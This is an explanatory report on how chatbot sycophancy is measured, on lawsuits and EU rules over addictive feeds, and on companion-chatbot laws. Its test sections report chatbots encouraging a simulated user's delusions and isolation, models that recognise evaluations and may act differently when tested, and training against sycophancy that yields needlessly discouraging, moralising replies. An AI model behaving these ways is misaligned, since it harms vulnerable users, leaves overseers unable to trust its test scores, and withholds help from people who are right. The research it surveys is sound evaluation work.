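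Quiz questions can't show whether a chatbot gradually gives in to a user, so researchers have written longer scripts. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), each scenario has 12 messages and begins with a lonely, curious or anxious user. The user then forms a delusional idea, withdraws from other people and finally asks for help in acting on it. Each scenario has an explicit version, in which the user states the delusion and the harmful intent, and an implicit one, in which the requests seem harmless. The implicit version may catch a chatbot that passes the explicit one by reacting only to alarming words.

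*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) uses 30 messages, one for each simulated day, from a stressed and sleep-deprived man who grows suspicious of technology. The researchers sent them to 15 models in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. A fixed script makes models easy to compare, but the simulated man moves towards psychosis whatever the chatbot tells him. With a real person, the chatbot's reply on the fifth day might prevent the crisis or bring it on sooner.

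### Have scores improved since 2025?

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally do better than their predecessors. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants and GPT-5 graded 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, reinforced delusions less and escalated less.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all from late 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. It has since reported further gains in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The one for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

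The improvement varies by subject and company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports mental health results comparable to those of its predecessor, Opus 5. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London compared several companies' chatbots by simulating a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions and isolated the user, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the situation, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

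These results suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy and that two of them have. They don't show how much sycophancy remains in everyday use. The tests use different definitions and scales, so a 70% drop on one and a halving on another can't be combined into a trend. Hall and Hart's experiment of October 2026 also provides contrary evidence, because a popular model with its default settings still affected people much as the validating chatbot did.

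### What the tests leave out

Most researchers test models through the API, the programming interface that lets software send questions to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between a model's behaviour there and in the chat product, so API test results may not reflect what customers get. Customers' chatbots may also have a memory, which made several models more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can pass every standard test while treating a small group of vulnerable users badly.

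Models also increasingly recognise tests. During automated audits, Anthropic examines its models' internal activity to see whether they treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had so far found only modest effects.

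A chatbot may fairly easily recognise that a script about a man who believes his router is sending him messages is a test. If the chatbot is firmer when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real users. A company could check for this by comparing the scores with a sample of real conversations on the same subjects, as Anthropic's study of personal advice makes possible.

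### When a chatbot disagrees too much

Training against sycophancy can make a chatbot needlessly negative. The Sonnet 5 system card reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The increase was much less striking than the fall in sycophancy, but many sycophancy tests would not have detected it because they include only users who are wrong.

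The following invented example compares two chatbots on false and true claims.

| | False claims corrected | True claims accepted | Wrong responses per 100 claims, if 80 are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80% | 95% | 8 |
| Chatbot B | 95% | 60% | 33 |

B does better when tested only on false claims, but in ordinary use it would make four times as many mistakes, nearly all of them by contradicting people who are right. A release test therefore needs both true and false claims, in roughly the proportions that users make them.

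The same problem arises when users object to an answer. A model that gives in when its answer was right is being sycophantic, but if the answer was wrong, the objection has helped it correct itself. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has too little space to finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one also suppresses the other.

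Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When users challenge every answer, it abandons 8 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, so it ends with 82 right. With an instruction to stand firm, it abandons only 4 and corrects only 5, so it ends with 81. A test that counted only abandoned answers would show sycophancy falling by half, even though the instruction made the model's final answers slightly less accurate.

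*Room to Reconsider* found that the models it tested, when given enough room to reason, corrected themselves more often than they gave in to the user. It therefore recommends that tests allow full-length replies and report how often models do each. Developers who test this way may find that letting a model reason for longer helps more than telling it not to give in.

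## Courts and regulators

If only one company makes its feed or chatbot less engaging, it may lose users to rivals. Courts and regulators can require the change of every company, but they may first have to decide whether a company is responsible for a habit it denies wanting. Juries in the United States and officials in Europe faced this question in 2026.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram before her teens. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she testified that she used to run to the bathroom at school to check her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury found that both companies had been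 negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn of the risks. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). These amounts are tiny for such companies, but the trial was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits. The same award in every one of them would total $12 billion.

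Kaley had to prove that social media had been a "substantial factor" in her illness, but not that it was the only cause or the main one (Janjevic, 2026, *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case*). Meta's lawyers pointed to her troubled home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Jurors could accept that her home life had harmed her and still find in her favour. They did not decide how much of her illness came from the apps, or whether social media harms young people in general.

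### Scrolling and ranking

Section 230, a 1996 law, usually protects American technology companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore based their case on how the companies had built the apps. They blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and called the result a "digital casino". They argued that autoplay could make people use the platforms for longer and less intentionally, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

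Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Both take away a moment when someone might decide to leave, so in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they would help the impulsive self prolong a session. An engineer can remove either feature without retraining a model, but changing the ranking means changing the weights or what the system learns to predict.

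A claim that the feed had picked the wrong videos for Kaley would have come much closer to blaming the companies for other people's posts. Even with the focus on design, lawyers for both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into what Section 230 protects. The verdict therefore did not find engagement-based ranking defective. A company could respond by adding stopping points without changing its ranking formula. But endless scrolling and ranking are hard to separate in practice, since few people would keep scrolling through posts that bored them.

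### Did the companies intend compulsive use?

Kaley's lawyers argued that Meta and Google had deliberately made their products addictive and knew they were harming young people. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, called this "the engineering of addiction". The companies denied these claims, and Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media.

The jury saw internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users, including one with the advice that to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta valued return visits from children, including those it officially barred. They are weaker evidence that anyone at Meta wanted children to be unable to stop, because a company can also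 value return visits as a sign that people like its product.

Mark Zuckerberg relied on that second reading in his testimony. He said that young users' safety had always been a priority, and asked why people who weren't having a good experience would "keep using the product". This argument from revealed preference is weak for users who misjudge their own self-control. Allcott and colleagues found that many adults misjudge theirs, and there is little reason to expect 11-year-olds to be more accurate.

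Lanier also told the jury that top officials at both companies had known about the harm. A company can know about a harm without intending it. For example, it might choose features by how often people return, learn that some return compulsively, and continue anyway, accepting the compulsion for the sake of growth.

The verdict is consistent with this description but does not prove it. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and does not require intent to harm. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury could therefore award them without finding that anyone had wanted Kaley to become addicted.

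If the plaintiffs are right about intention, the companies privately wanted compulsive use and rejected it only in their public statements. If the companies are right that they didn't intend it, compulsive use is a fault by their own standards, and they should want to remove it whether or not a court makes them. Their defence in court therefore makes it harder for them to justify the behaviour itself.

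### Appeals and settlements

In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, denied both companies a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that she also refused to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. Both left their detailed arguments for later filings.

Most of the cases due to follow have ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenage plaintiffs, began with jury selection on 28 October. Meta settled with one just before the trial and, two days into it, with the other, which left Snap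 as the only defendant.

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay a total of up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The deal cut short a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was expected to testify, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement can change a product faster than an appeal can, but it doesn't determine what the company intended.

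Two other large judgments against Meta in 2026, both in New Mexico, concerned different conduct. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms, in a case about child predators. In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal against that penalty.

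### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can therefore act if a company failed to look for harm or did too little about it, without having to prove that the company wanted to cause it.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought TikTok's tools for managing screen time were too easy to dismiss. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender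 system.

Luo and colleagues' study of bedtime reminders showed that breaks do not always work as intended. If TikTok introduces breaks, someone will need to check how its recommendation algorithm adapts to them.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

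On 6 November the Commission also challenged TikTok's ranking, provisionally finding that the "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told reporters they knew of no regulator anywhere that had taken such action against engagement-based recommendation before.

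The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used TikTok's internal documents and data. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips showing what someone eats in a day. Their complaint is about repetition, so removing individual videos would not resolve it. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

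Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. Unlike removing autoplay, this would change what the algorithm optimises. But explicit wishes can be harmful too. Stray and colleagues give the example of a person with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. A feed that followed requests would still show that person the videos.

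TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can still contest all these findings before the Commission makes a final decision. Its defence may be harder because, according to the Commission, TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This shows that TikTok knew about the risk and had a possible remedy, but not that it wanted the harm, since a control group is the normal way to test whether a change works.

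Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds, because the same duties apply to them.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, but so can a list of the most popular videos in a country, which can still reward engagement.

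The duty to offer an alternative feed does not change the default, so people have to find the alternative and choose it. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that switching the algorithm off does not fully remove its influence, because people still follow the accounts it led them to.

### Two proposed European laws

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act in November. Neither is law yet. The proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*.

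Article 9 of the KIDS Act would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The words "or likely" would let regulators act without settling the dispute between the two sides in Los Angeles. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the article names autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and features that penalise them for not returning regularly. Other provisions would generally bar children under 13 from having their own accounts, require those aged 13 and 14 to use a restricted account supervised by a parent, and let older teenagers open accounts themselves.

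The proposal would also ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Martin reports that officials took this idea directly from the TikTok investigation. Guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors had already distinguished clicks and scrolling from explicit feedback, a regulatory first according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The new rule would be binding, but the word "solely" could make it easy to satisfy. In the earlier example of the photograph and the political jab, a survey score with a weight below about 0.33 left the jab ranked first. A platform could comply by adding such a score and still show children much the same posts as before.

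The Digital Fairness Act would cover adults as well. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it.

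Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that one clause would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like a decision to buy something. Consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so a feed design that makes people scroll for longer than they would have chosen could be unfair even if it costs them no money. The Commission's estimate of the benefits, €13.7 billion a year in harm avoided, includes the value of lost time.

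The proposal would also give users an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. People who enjoy autoplay could keep it, but the switch wouldn't help those who never turn it off, who may be the ones with the weakest self-control. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users.

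### Rules for companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots so far regulate mainly what users see and how the chatbot behaves.

| Law | Status | Main duties | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | None |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if people could be misled; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | None |
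| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed in September 2026 | Avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent; assess risks before release | None stated expressly |

An earlier draft of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Under the current law, a company can train a companion to prolong conversations as long as it provides the required notices and safeguards. A reminder after three hours also comes too late to counter the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which took effect within seconds.

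The European proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that constant empathy and agreement can make a chatbot feel like a friend, and that such behaviour can come from training, which Article 14 does not expressly address. A rule about results can still affect training indirectly. If rewarding continued conversation makes a chatbot clingy, the provider would have to change the reward or remove the behaviour some other way.

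A rule about training alone would also miss how companies select models. A company could remove engagement from its rewards and then choose among finished models by how often test users come back, as OpenAI employees say happened with GPT-4o. A rule about behaviour would cover both training and model selection, provided that regulators can measure the behaviour. Roeingh doubts that this will be easy, because dependence may build up over months of messages that each look harmless, and a 10-year-old may respond differently from a 17-year-old.

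Article 14 would also stop chatbots from using a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it, such as when a child mentioned suicide the night before. The ban might also reduce sycophancy, since memory made several models more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' experiment. But they suspected that the instruction to personalise was part of the cause, and a chatbot could still follow that instruction within a single conversation.

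### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

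The states' main allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, so they could win by showing that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI claimed, without showing that training on approval made it less safe. If OpenAI lost, it could meet its obligations with more careful advertising, stricter age checks and clearer warnings, without changing its training.

The lawsuits could still reveal more about training than any of the new laws would. OpenAI has never published the return-visit figures from its A/B test of the April 2025 update. Courts can order a company to hand over such records and order its staff to testify under oath. But a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence out of public view.
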